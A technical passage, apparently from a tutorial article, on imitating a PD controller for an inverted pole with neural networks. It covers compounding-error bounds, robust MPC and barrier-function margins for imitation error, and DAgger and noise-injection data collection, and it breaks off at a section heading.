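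But it covers the clone only when the clone does not explore. If the behaviour policy picks one of the two actions at random on 2% of steps, it differs from the controller on about 1% of steps, and it differs at least once in more than 99% of 500-step runs.

### Why the count fails for continuous actions

With a continuous force, the clone's action almost never equals the teacher's exactly. Under the coupling argument, any difference is a mistake, even if the PD law commands −1.7453 rad/s² and the clone commands −1.7454. So ε is 1 and the bound Tε is 500, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

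Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that more data does not solve this problem. Given n exact samples of a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1, a learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n. Yet in the worst case, however large n is, it still has probability 1 of missing the exact value at a new point. More recent bounds remove the dependence on T by using a stricter loss based on probabilities, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that these bounds implicitly impose the same requirement.

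There are two ways to make the coupling work again on the pole, each with a drawback. The first is to round the controller's commands. Suppose the engineer rounds the PD law's command to the nearest whole rad/s² and records the rounded controller. Rounding adds an error of at most 0.5 rad/s², well within the allowance of 1.57 rad/s², so the rounded controller still keeps a pole released at rest inside 9°. The clone now chooses from a short list of actions, and Tε again limits the chance that it departs from the rounded controller. The drawback is that the clone has to learn exactly where the command changes from one value to the next, and it will disagree with the controller most often in states near those boundaries.

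Cao and Xie show that, for rounding in general, the effect of the error grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. Dividing the action range into bins is relatively safe in this respect, but a learned coding of the actions can have a small error on the demonstrations and still lead to large losses.

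The other way is to add the same Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to both the controller and the clone. In any given state, their actions then follow two bell curves with slightly different centres, which overlap almost completely. If the clone's root-mean-square error is Δ over runs of the noisy controller, a standard inequality limits the total variation distance between the two distributions of runs to √T·Δ/(2σ). For σ = 2.5 rad/s², Δ = 0.01 rad/s² and T = 500, this is about 4.5%. At that noise level the PD law is almost never outside 9°, so a noisy clone would leave the safe region in few runs. But Δ has to be measured on recordings of the noisy controller, because the PD law without noise visits far fewer states.

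### Exponential growth, even on stable systems

Neither device helps when the recordings come from an exact controller and the action is continuous, which is the setting Simchowitz and colleagues study. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each from a deterministic expert in a noiseless system. It isn't given the system's dynamics and cannot interact with the system before it delivers a policy.

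The assumptions otherwise favour the learner. The expert and the dynamics are smooth, and their outputs never change faster than a fixed multiple of their inputs. The system is also stable in a strong sense. For any two starting states x₁ and x₁' and any two sequences of actions u and u', the states satisfy

‖x_{t+1} − x'_{t+1}‖ ≤ C·ρ^t·‖x₁ − x₁'‖ + Σ C·ρ^(t−k)·‖u_k − u'_k‖

where C is a constant, ρ is below 1 and the sum runs over the steps k up to t. In other words, the effect of a different start or a different action fades at an exponential rate. This holds for the system left alone and also for the system under the expert's control. The pole meets only half of this condition, because it falls when the motor is off.

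Their main theorem concerns what they call simple policies. A simple policy has no memory, its average action is a smooth function of the state, and any randomness is the same in every state. An ordinary network with smooth activations qualifies, with or without Gaussian noise of a fixed size, so the definition takes in the kind of clone that most engineers would train first. The theorem states that there are families of problems in which a learner can make its error on the expert's data as small as a constant times ε_n, where ε_n shrinks as n grows, but for any method that returns a simple policy there is a problem in the family where the cost in use is at least

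C₂ · min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)}

L and M bound the slope and curvature of the learned policy, and C₂ does not depend on n or H. The factor 1.05^H doubles about every 14 steps and reaches 131 after 100. Adding demonstrations does little to offset this growth. In one of the families, ε_n falls as 1/√n, so cancelling a factor of 131 takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations.

A companion theorem shows that this growth occurs with a probability that stays above a fixed level, so its size is not due to a few disastrous runs. The result holds however the learner uses the data, and covers behaviour cloning, methods that infer a reward from the demonstrations, and offline reinforcement learning with access to the true cost. If the final policy is still simple, an engineer cannot avoid the growth by switching from imitation to offline learning on the same recordings, as in the dataset route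 that Lim and colleagues describe.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a harsher result for systems that are unstable without control. Even though the expert stabilises the system, any learner's cost in use is at least a constant times min{2^H·ε_n, 1}, including learners with memory or highly irregular policies. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) conclude from this, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, that changing the algorithm cannot help here unless the demonstrations change too.

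This theorem doesn't cover the pole, although the pole is unstable without control. The theorem holds for H up to ½·e^(d/8), where d is the number of state variables. A run of 500 steps requires d to be at least 56, and CartPole has four. Simchowitz and colleagues also note that a learner can avoid exponential growth in some unstable systems with one variable. The pole's zero-error clone shows only that imitation can go wrong in a small unstable system.

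### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems with identical demonstrations. Each system has two coordinates, x and y. The expert keeps x at zero, so only y varies in the demonstrations, and both its variation and the expert's response to it are the same in the two systems. The expert's response to x differs between the systems, but the demonstrations don't show this because x is always zero.

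A learner that copies the response to y still has to choose some gain a on x. With the numbers that the proof uses, each step then multiplies x by

1.25 + a in system 1

a − 0.9375 in system 2

For x to shrink, a must lie between −2.25 and −0.25 in system 1 and between −0.0625 and 1.9375 in system 2. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of a makes x shrink in both systems. The best compromise makes x grow by about 9% per step in each system, and any other value makes it grow faster in one of them.

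Both systems are stable without control, so the learner could keep them stable by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert. In system 1, the link between x and y restrains x. The expert cancels that link and compensates with strong feedback on x. A learner that copies the demonstrations reproduces the cancellation but has no data on the feedback that made it safe.

Something must also push x away from zero. A learner can recover a noise-free linear policy exactly, which leaves no error to do this. So Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the runs in another part of the state space, where the expert's action follows a complicated curve. The learner's small fitting error on that curve moves x slightly off zero after one step, and the wrong feedback multiplies that deviation from then on.

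The cloned pole controller failed in the same way. Its training data lay on the line θ' = −2θ, but its safety depended on its gain on deviations from that line.

### The experiment and the exceptions

Simchowitz and colleagues also built a four-variable system of this kind and trained policies on 8,192 demonstrations. They tested each method from 80 starting states over runs of up to 32 steps, and measured how far the system moved in the direction where the expert stays at zero. With ordinary behaviour cloning using a squared-error loss, this deviation grew rapidly during the run. It also grew during training while the loss on held-out demonstrations fell, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have selected one of the worse policies.

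Random actions did better than every learned policy. They caused larger deviations at first, but the deviations faded because the system is stable when left alone. This shows that the harm came from the learned feedback and not from the system. The system was built to be difficult, so the result is little evidence of how often such cases arise in practice.

*Diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, had smaller deviations than plain cloning. Action chunking reduced the deviations further and avoided exponential growth. The policy does not react to the state during a chunk, so it cannot apply wrong feedback, and the stable system recovers. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential compounding when the system is stable by itself. Chunking would be risky on the pole, because deviations double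 every 0.22 seconds while the policy is not reacting.

Lazzati and colleagues found that a policy can get the same benefit without chunks by acting on older observations. In their analysis, a memoryless clone can have growth of 2^H even when its average error is small at every step. A policy that acts on the observation from k steps earlier has growth of at most (k+1)^(H/k), the same as chunks of length k, because earlier states have had less time to drift. This is a large improvement, but for k = 10 and H = 100 the bound is still about 26 billion.

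To explain which features of a policy matter, Simchowitz and colleagues reduce the problem to one variable. At each step x becomes ρx + u or −ρx + u, with ρ above 1, and the learner doesn't know which. A smooth policy without memory behaves like u = kx near zero, and this makes x grow in at least one of the two cases. Dropping any one of the restrictions on simple policies opens a way out:

- A policy that depends on time can alternate between u = ρx and u = −ρx. One of them cancels the drift, and x is at zero within two steps.
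- A policy with memory can compare its last action with the result, work out the sign, and cancel the drift from then on.
- A policy whose randomness depends on the state can choose between the two actions by a coin toss. Each toss has an even chance of sending x to zero for good.
- A policy without smoothness can switch between the two actions in ever narrower bands around zero.

The coin toss keeps the expected loss modest, but the bad runs are very bad, which matters for safety. Every wrong guess multiplies the deviation by 2ρ. If ρ is 1.1 and the initial error is a thousandth of the safety limit, nine wrong guesses in a row push the deviation past the limit, which happens once in 512 runs. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that for smooth policies with this more general kind of randomness, either the error still grows exponentially, or it shrinks more slowly with additional data than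 the error on the demonstrations does.

### Spread-out data and known dynamics

Simple policies can succeed if the demonstrations cover more of the state space. Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution of states *well spread* if it has a density that changes gradually over a convex region and places little probability near the edge. Suppose that the expert's states are well spread, the expert and the clone are smooth, and the expert stabilises the system. When the error on the demonstrations is small enough, the cost in use is then at most

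c · H · d · C²/(1 − ρ)² · (error on the demonstrations + √ν)

where ν is the probability near the edge and c depends on how smooth and how large the two policies are. The growth with H is linear, and the result doesn't require the system to be stable without control.

The proof uses the clone's average error to bound its error throughout a neighbourhood. If a smooth function is small on average over a region with width in every direction, it cannot be large just beside the sampled points. So for most starting states, the clone's error is small throughout a tube around the expert's trajectory. Because the expert's control loop is stable, the clone then stays inside the tube. The same reasoning showed that the pole stays within 9° for errors up to 1.57 rad/s².

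Recordings of the settled pole fail this condition completely because they fill a line rather than an area. Recordings from many starting angles and velocities come much closer. Simchowitz and colleagues say their proof should extend to data that are well spread only when all time steps are pooled, which would let varied starts provide the required spread.

Two assumptions made by Simchowitz and colleagues don't fit an engineer copying a hand-designed controller well. They assume that the data come from the controller's own runs, but the engineer can use the controller's formula to compute the right action in any state. They also assume that the learner doesn't know the dynamics, but the engineer usually has a model of the system. Simchowitz and colleagues stress that their lower bound for stable systems depends on this second assumption. A learner that knew the dynamics could search only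 among policies that stabilise the system, although this might take a great deal of computation. For those policies, the extra cost is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the summed error on the demonstrations, where C and ρ now describe the system under the clone's control.

On the pole, the search is easy. Under the model θ'' = 10θ + u, a zero-error clone is stable only if its velocity gain b is above 2. This rules out −6θ but leaves other clones besides the PD law. The clone with b = 2.5 and an angle gain of 11 fits the settled recordings perfectly and is stable on the model. But if the real motor delivers 90% of the commanded torque, the effective angle gain is 9.9, below the 10 needed to counter gravity, and the pole falls. The PD law, with an angle gain of 20, would keep the pole up even if the motor delivered only 60% of the commanded torque.

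## Designing the reference controller to tolerate imitation error

Engineers build margin into a controller to allow for weak motors, gusts and modelling errors, and the same margin covers imitation error. If the controller is safe for every disturbance up to size ε, and the clone's action never differs from the controller's by more than ε, then the clone is safe too.

*Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) groups methods for replacing a model predictive controller with a neural network by whether they preserve the controller's guarantees strictly, with some probability or not at all. One prominent way to preserve them is to design a reference controller that stays safe even when its actions are wrong by up to ε, then train the network until its imitation error is below ε.

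### The theorem

Let k(x) be the reference controller's action in state x. Let S be the set of states where V ≤ c, for some function V, and suppose S lies inside the safe region. The argument needs two conditions:

1. At every state on the boundary of S, V does not increase when the machine receives the action k(x) + e, for any error e of size at most ε.
2. At every state in S, the clone's action differs from k(x) by at most ε.

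Under these conditions, every run of the clone that starts in S stays in S. As before, the clone's error acts as a disturbance on the reference controller. A run can leave S only by crossing its boundary while V increases. The boundary is part of S, so condition 2 ensures that the error there is at most ε, and condition 1 then ensures that V does not increase.

The result holds for runs of any length and for any training method. Because Condition 2 bounds the error uniformly, covariate shift is no longer a danger, and the result does not conflict with the exponential growth in error that Simchowitz and colleagues proved. The hard part is proving Condition 2 for a neural network. Filters that check each action at run time do not need this proof.

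*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) applies the same idea to whole trajectories instead of a set. It assumes that trajectories under the teacher converge towards each other (*contraction*) and uses this to bound how far the clone's trajectory strays from the teacher's.

### The allowance on the pole

The Lyapunov function used earlier for the pole, 10θ² + θ'², provides no margin for imitation error. With an error e in the action, its rate of change is −14θ'² + 2θ'e. However small e is, the function increases when the pole moves slowly enough in the direction of the error, because the second term is then larger than the first.

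The engineer needs a function that decreases at every state except upright. For a linear loop, the usual method is to choose the rate of decrease first and then solve for the function. Let x be the vector of angle and angular velocity, in radians and radians per second. Under the PD law x' = Ax, with A = [[0, 1], [−10, −7]]. Take V = xᵀPx and require V to fall at the rate θ² + θ'². This gives the *Lyapunov equation* AᵀP + PA = −Q, with Q equal to the identity matrix I. Written out, it is three linear equations for the entries of P:

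−20·p₁₂ = −1

p₁₁ − 7·p₁₂ − 10·p₂₂ = 0

2·p₁₂ − 14·p₂₂ = −1

The solution is P = [[1.136, 0.05], [0.05, 0.0786]]. The largest level set that stays within 9° is V ≤ 0.0272. This ellipse includes the pole at rest at any angle up to 8.9°, and speeds up to 34°/s.

With an error in the action, the rate of change becomes

V' = −|x|² + 2(0.05θ + 0.0786θ')·e

The bracket is at most 0.0931·|x|, so V' is at most −|x|² + 0.186·|x|·ε. This bound is zero or negative whenever |x| is at least 0.186ε. The boundary point nearest the origin has |x| = 0.155, so the ellipse is invariant for every error up to 0.155/0.186, or about 0.83 rad/s².

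A pole released at rest inside 9° tolerated 1.57 rad/s², nearly twice as much. Intermediate calculations show where the difference comes from:

| What must hold | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|
| The norm bound proves the ellipse invariant | 0.83 rad/s² |
| The ellipse is in fact invariant | 1.04 rad/s² |
| No start in the ellipse ever passes 9° | 1.29 rad/s² |
| No release at rest inside 9° ever passes 9° | 1.57 rad/s² |

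The norm bound is loose because it combines the boundary state nearest the origin with the most harmful error direction, and the two do not occur at the same state. At the state that limits the ellipse, the pole is at about 8.5° and moving outward at 5°/s. The step from 1.04 to 1.29 arises because some runs leave the ellipse but still turn back before 9°. The last step comes from the moving starts, because a pole already moving outward is harder to stop.

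An allowance of 0.83 is still generous, about a sixth of the largest command the PD law gives in the ellipse. It also rules out the clone u = −6θ, which had no training error but dropped the pole. That clone's error reaches 4.4 rad/s² inside the ellipse.

A smaller error also brings the pole closer to upright. V falls until the pole is in a smaller ellipse whose width is proportional to ε. For ε = 0.4 rad/s², the pole ends up within 4.3° of upright by the norm bound, although the largest lean that such an error can maintain is 2.3°.

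### Robust MPC and a statistical test

An MPC often plans to run right up to a constraint because performance is best there, so a small error in the action can violate the constraint. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by designing the MPC to tolerate errors of up to ε in its actions.

Their MPC plans with constraints that become tighter further into the future. At step k of the plan, the allowed range of each state shrinks by the fraction

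s·(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r)

where s is proportional to ε, and r is a number below 1 that describes how quickly feedback can bring neighbouring trajectories together. The planned path therefore leaves room for the deviations that errors could cause by then. Hertneck and colleagues prove that if the optimisation has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, for any sequence of errors up to ε. The constraints hold throughout, and the system converges to a neighbourhood of the target.

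They tested the method on a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables and an unstable operating point. The action was the coolant flow, which could range from 0 to 2, and the allowed error was 0.0051, about 0.26% of that range. By the end of the 180-step plan, the constraints had tightened by about 27%. They solved the MPC problem at 1.6 million grid points and trained a network with three small hidden layers on the results.

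The researchers could not guarantee in advance that the network's error would be below 0.0051 everywhere, so they tested it statistically. They ran the network in simulation from random starting states and compared its action with the MPC's at every step. A run passed if the error stayed within the limit until the system was close to the target. By *Hoeffding's inequality*, the observed pass rate over p independent runs is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)) of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For 34,980 runs and δ = 1%, this margin is 0.87 percentage points. The observed rate was 99.87%, so the researchers could be 99% confident that at least 99% of runs meet the limit and are therefore safe.

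The clone itself generates the test runs, so the test has the advantage of checking the states that the clone reaches. But it establishes less than condition 2, because about 45 of the runs exceeded the limit at some point. Those runs were not necessarily unsafe, since staying within the limit is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The guarantee holds with a stated probability over random starting states, and it depends on the simulator's model of the reactor.

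The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a quad-core PC. The network computed an action in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the MPC. With an earlier robust MPC design, the allowed error would have been at most 10⁻⁴¹, which Hertneck and colleagues say makes the learning intractable. *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) kept Hertneck and colleagues' robust design but replaced the network with a kernel method, which interpolates between stored samples. This method completed the same reactor example in 9 hours.

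### Control barrier functions

A Lyapunov function shows that the system returns to its target, which is more than safety requires. A *control barrier function* h shows only that the state stays in a set. It is non-negative on the set and negative outside it. Its rate of change under an action u has the form

h' = A(x) + B(x)·u

where B measures how strongly the action affects h. At every state in the set, some action must achieve

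h' ≥ −α·h

for a fixed positive α. (The general definition allows any suitable increasing function of h on the right.) Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary, where h = 0, it may not fall at all. A controller that always satisfies the condition therefore keeps the state in the set. For the pole, h = 0.0272 − xᵀPx is a control barrier function, and the PD law satisfies the condition throughout the ellipse.

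Satisfying this condition does not guarantee any tolerance for error. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, give the example

x' = −x + x²·u

with the safe set x ≤ 2. The controller u = 0 is safe, because x then decays towards zero. If a constant error of 1 is added to the action, a run that starts at x = 2 grows without limit. The factor x² makes the error more powerful as the state grows, and the controller does nothing to counter it.

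Their remedy is to add a push in the direction that raises h, in proportion to the influence of the action:

u = k(x) + B(x)/μ

A smaller μ gives a stronger push. If an error d then enters the action, it changes h' by B·d, while the push adds B²/μ. Completing the square shows that

B²/μ + B·d ≥ −μd²/4

so h' ≥ −α·h − μd²/4. When h has fallen to −μd²/(4α), the right side is zero and h cannot fall further. The error may push the state out of the original set, but only into a slightly larger set whose size the engineer controls through μ. Kolathaya and Ames call this property *input-to-state safety*. With μ = 1 and an error of 1, their example stays below x = 2.25. An engineer who must not exceed 2 at all can define h with a limit of 1.75 instead.

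### Cloning a barrier-based teacher from images

Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, combined this kind of margin with behaviour cloning. Their teacher knows the true state. At each state it takes the action v closest to that of an ordinary controller, subject to

A(x) + B(x)·v ≥ −α(h) + φ·B(x)² + a + b·|v|

The φ term allows for errors in the action, and the a and b terms allow for the distance between the machine's current state and the nearest state in the training data.

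The clone, which may see a camera image instead of the state, has to meet three conditions:

- Every point on the boundary of the safe set lies within a distance r₁ of a training state.
- The clone's error on the training data is at most M.
- Near the boundary, the clone's action changes by at most L times the distance between two states.

If φ, a and b are large enough, the clone keeps the system in a slightly enlarged safe set. The proof uses the fact that any state within r₂ of the boundary is within r₁ + r₂ of some training state, where the teacher's action satisfied the condition with a margin. The clone's action at the new state differs from the teacher's action at the training state by at most L(r₁ + r₂) + M, and the φ term compensates for this difference. The enlargement shrinks as φ grows.

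The training data need to cover only the boundary, because a trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing it. Deeper inside the set, the clone may act quite differently from the teacher and still be safe. In practice, φ is hard to choose because the engineer must set it before training, but how large it must be depends on L and M, which are known only afterwards.

Cosner and colleagues tested the method in two simulations, using an image network of about 3.4 million parameters. One was an inverted pendulum whose safe set extended to 45°, where the network received an image and the angular velocity. The other was a car on a track, where it received only the driver's view. Each teacher was built on an ordinary controller that was unsafe on its own. The pendulum's was too weak to hold it up, and the car's left the safe part of the track. The clones were started from a grid of states across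 each safe set. The lowest value of h was 0.028 for the pendulum and 0.030 for the car, so neither clone left its safe set, although their paths differed clearly from the teachers'.

These tests are encouraging but short, at one second per run for the pendulum and three for the car. Without control, this pendulum would still be within 45° one second after release at rest from 25°, so only runs that start closer to the edge test the clone. The theorem does not cover the car experiment either. Cosner and colleagues say they chose margins for it that were probably much smaller than the proof requires, because the constants are hard to estimate and a controller with the required margins would probably be too cautious.

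### What the margin costs

A controller that leaves room for errors cannot use all of the safe region. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-variable example, where the safe set is x₁ ≥ x₂ and the disturbance has size 3. The controller adds an extra push towards safety, which gets stronger as the parameter μ gets smaller. With μ = 1, the guarantee lets x₂ exceed x₁ by up to 2.25, and reducing μ to 0.1 cuts this to 0.225. But the undisturbed system, which settles at x₁ = 1 without this push, settles at x₁ = 2 when μ = 1 and at x₁ = 11 when μ = 0.1.

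Alan and colleagues reduce the performance loss by letting μ depend on h. They make μ small near the boundary, where the push is needed, and larger inside, where the push mainly hurts performance. They prove that safety still holds in a slightly enlarged set if μ never decreases as h increases, and they apply the method to the cruise control of a heavy truck.

An MPC must work within tighter constraints to tolerate imitation error. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) simulated a drone that moves vertically and allowed an error of 3 N in a thrust that could range from −30 to 30 N. By the end of a 30-step plan, this had removed about 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. The loss is large because they assume that nothing corrects a deviation once it has occurred, so the bound on it grows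 by 5% per step. Feedback can limit this growth. Hertneck and colleagues assume such feedback in their reactor example, where the tightening could not exceed about 50%, however long the plan.

Much of the margin may also go unused. In a second example, a reactor with four concentrations, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 0.05, but the largest error in 16,000 evaluations was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of that. Reducing the allowance to match would have required more training points for their proof to hold.

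On the pole, the cost depends on how the engineer obtains the margin. The barrier method's extra push B/μ is −(0.1θ + 0.157θ')/μ, which just adds to the two PD gains. With μ = 0.02 the gains rise to 25 and 14.9. The table compares these with the original gains and with a pair chosen by hand:

| Gains (angle, velocity) | Error for which the ellipse is invariant | Time from rest at 9° to 1° | Largest command in the ellipse |
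|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 7 | 1.04 rad/s² | 1.35 s | 4.8 rad/s² |
| 25 and 14.9 | 2.2 rad/s² | 2.1 s | 9.1 rad/s² |
| 30 and 9 | 2.5 rad/s² | 0.85 s | 6.5 rad/s² |

The barrier method doubles the tolerance but slows the recovery. Gains of 30 and 9 tolerate slightly more and recover faster than the original controller. They need a stronger motor than the original gains and pass on more sensor noise, because each degree of error in the measured angle changes the command by 30°/s² instead of 20°/s². So more tolerance does not always mean slower recovery, and a user who can tune two gains by hand may do better that way than with the general formula.

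A teacher with more margin can produce a better clone. Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, designed a predictive controller whose Lyapunov function must fall by a minimum amount at each step, and trained a network to imitate it. They compared three values of this minimum on a simulated pendulum, measuring total deviation from upright over 1,000 random starts. Raising the minimum from the smallest value to the largest barely changed the teacher's deviation, from 8.51 to 8.45, but reduced the clone's from 12.0 to 6.4. Their proof assumes that the imitation error is bounded and does not enforce limits on the state, so it covers stability and accuracy but does not show that the pendulum stays in a safe region.

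*On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (2021) found that, with linear teachers, adding a stability requirement to the training helped most when the teacher was close to instability. Even small imitation errors can make a policy copied from such a teacher unstable.

### What a PD user must add

Most of these proofs concern MPC or barrier-based teachers, whose design already includes a stated error tolerance. A PD law does not include one, so its user has to find an invariant set and a tolerance, as the calculation with P does for the pole. A PID law needs a larger calculation because the accumulated tracking error is a third state variable.

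Outside pushes and all other imperfections count against this allowance of 0.83 rad/s². On the pole, replacing sin θ with θ uses less than 0.01 rad/s² of it. The calculation also assumes that the controller responds continuously. A program that updates the command 50 times a second holds each command for 0.02 seconds while the pole keeps moving. In the worst case, this alone creates an error of about 0.49 rad/s², compared with 0.05 rad/s² at 500 updates a second. The motor must also be able to deliver the 4.8 rad/s² that the PD law can command in the ellipse.

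The clone's error must stay below the remaining allowance at every state in the ellipse, including those with speeds up to 34°/s. Ordinary recordings do not reach such speeds. Under the PD law, a pole released at rest from 9° never exceeds about 10°/s. The user should therefore compute the formula's action at states spread over the whole ellipse.

Users with a linear model can instead guarantee the clone's stability and safety directly, without working out how much imitation error the PD law can tolerate. *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) derives conditions under which a neural network controller is stable and safe on a linear system, using a Lyapunov function and bounds on how far the network's activation functions can depart from straight lines. Training under these conditions reduces the imitation error and enlarges the set of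 starting states from which the network brings the system to its target.

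## Collecting demonstrations where the learned policy will go wrong

A controller with a wide margin can tolerate a poor clone, but an engineer can also try to improve the clone by collecting better data. The clone u = −6θ dropped the pole even though it matched every recorded action exactly. The recordings contained only settled motion, with θ' = −2θ in every state, so they gave no evidence of how the PD law responds in other states. A hand-designed controller is an unusually good source of the missing data, because an engineer can use its formula to compute the action for any state, whereas a human demonstrator has to bring the machine into a state to show what to do there.

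Adding one state to the recordings is enough for a linear clone to recover the pole's PD controller exactly. At θ = 0.1 rad and θ' = 0, the PD law commands −2 rad/s², while the clone −6θ commands only −0.6. Every linear clone that fits the settled recordings has an angle gain of 6 + 2b, where b is its velocity gain. Matching the PD law at the new state requires an angle gain of 20, so b must be 7, and these are the PD law's gains.

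A general network needs many such states, enough to make up a fair share of the training data. Otherwise, a dangerous mistake in those states will barely raise the training loss. Suppose the engineer adds just the one new state to 1,000 settled ones. The clone −6θ then has a mean squared error of 1.4²/1001, or about 0.002. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.04 rad/s², so the clone still looks like an excellent copy.

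With two state variables, the engineer can cover the whole set. A grid with 1° and 1°/s spacing has about 950 states inside the PD law's ellipse, V ≤ 0.0272, and computing their actions takes almost no time. A helicopter model with 12 state variables would need 10¹² states for only ten values of each variable. If the reference controller is an MPC, each action also requires an optimisation. In larger problems the engineer therefore has to choose the states at which to query the controller, and the most useful are those the clone will reach through its own errors.

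### New states need new actions

Adding noisy copies of the recorded states does not supply the missing data if each copy keeps the action recorded for the original state. *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* notes that its copies "do not provide recovery-action labels".

On the pole, the copies do harm. A copy off the line θ' = −2θ keeps the action of the original state on the line, so the network learns not to respond to deviations from the line. If the noise is small and equally large in radians and radians per second, the best linear fit has an angle gain of 1.2 and a velocity gain of −2.4, which is the unstable clone that gradient descent found earlier. Other noise mixtures give other gains, but the angle gain never exceeds 6, and the pole needs more than 10 to overcome gravity. If the program recomputes the PD law's action for each copy,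 the fit recovers the gains of 20 and 7.

### Letting the clone drive

DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed for compounding error, finds the clone's own states by letting the clone run the machine:

1. The teacher runs the machine, and the program trains a first clone on the recording.
2. The clone runs the machine. The program records the states it visits and asks the teacher for the right action in each one.
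3. The program adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new clone on the whole set.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for a number of rounds, the program keeps the clone that does best on validation data.

Suppose the first clone of the pole's controller is −6θ. Under this clone, a slight draught starts a growing motion in which θ' = 2θ. The PD law's action in these states is −34θ. These states lie on a different line from the settled states, so adding one such run to the settled data lets a linear fit recover the PD law. Adding more settled runs would not, because their states all lie on the same line.

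Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the clones satisfies

expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the teacher + u·T·ε_N + a constant

where T is the number of steps and ε_N is the lowest average rate of disagreement with the teacher that any one policy could achieve over all the rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. A stable controller soon corrects a single wrong push, so u stays small however long the run lasts, and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². With T = 500, a disagreement rate of 0.0001 and u = 5, it is 0.25 plus the constant. The bound for ordinary cloning was 25. If the teacher cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

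This bound counts disagreements, so for a continuous force it is as uninformative as the earlier T²ε bound. A companion theorem covers continuous actions and shows that one of the clones has a small average loss in the states that clone itself visits, provided that some policy can fit all the collected data well. Both theorems assume that the loss is strongly convex, which can hold for linear clones but generally doesn't for neural networks.

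Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game where a person steered a kart around a track that floats in space. An ordinary clone did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all similar and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of data per round, the clone never fell off the track.

The game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a physical machine may not survive the early rounds, when the clone is at its worst and has full control. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) tested DAgger on a simulated walking humanoid and found that the policies it ran during training earned over 80% less reward than the teacher. An engineer can reduce the risk by letting the teacher choose some of the actions. Ross and colleagues allow the teacher to choose each action with a probability β that shrinks from round to round, but they report that the version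 in which the clone takes over completely after the first round often performs best.

An engineer with a good simulator can let the clone fail there harmlessly and use the controller's formula to label the states automatically. Laskey and colleagues note that human teachers find this labelling tedious. Without a simulator, the engineer can end each run early. On the pole, the PD law could take over as soon as the angle reaches 3°. The pole is then moving outward at 6°/s, and this state is still well inside the ellipse of states from which the PD law keeps the pole within 9°. The states recorded up to that point are enough to identify both gains.

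### Disturbing the controller instead

The teacher can also be made to visit unusual states itself. In *noise injection*, the program adds random noise to the teacher's command before it reaches the motor, but records the original command. The noise takes the machine off course, and the teacher's next commands show how to bring it back. Unlike in the noisy copies, each state gets its own correct action, and the teacher remains in control throughout.

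Laskey and colleagues argue that the size of the noise should match the clone's own errors, so that the noisy teacher visits roughly the states that the clone will visit. Their method, DART, trains a clone, measures how far its actions differ from the teacher's on held-out demonstrations, and sets the variance of the noise to the mean squared difference. It can then scale the noise up if the engineer expects larger errors in use. DART collects more demonstrations at the new noise level, retrains the clone and repeats the procedure.

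Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking machines, with a trained network as the teacher. DART matched DAgger's performance on all four. On the humanoid, its noise reduced the teacher's reward by only 5% during data collection, and it took a third of DAgger's computing time. Noise of a fixed size in every direction did poorly and led to unsafe policies. In another test, people demonstrated the task for a physical robot, which had to clear a path to a bottle in a cluttered cupboard. Ordinary cloning succeeded 49% of the time and DART 79%. With twice the noise, DART's success rate was 72%, perhaps because the people found it harder to compensate.

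DART's rule for setting the noise doesn't help when the recordings are as uninformative as those of the settled pole. The clone −6θ has no error on them, so the rule would set the noise to zero, and the next recordings would be just as uninformative. The engineer therefore has to choose some noise for the first demonstrations.

On the pole, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 rad/s², redrawn 50 times a second, was small enough that the PD law almost always kept the pole within 9°. The noise makes the angle and speed vary independently, with standard deviations of 1.7° and about 5.4°/s, so the recordings provide the spread-out data needed, covering an area instead of a line. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that noise which excites the whole state space limits the clone's deviation, although larger noise also adds a drift that more data cannot remove.

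But the edge of the PD law's ellipse is at least five standard deviations away, so the recordings will contain almost no states near it. Those are the states where an error is most likely to take the pole out of the ellipse. Larger noise would push the pole there more often, but it would also push it past 9° during data collection.

### Pushing towards the limit

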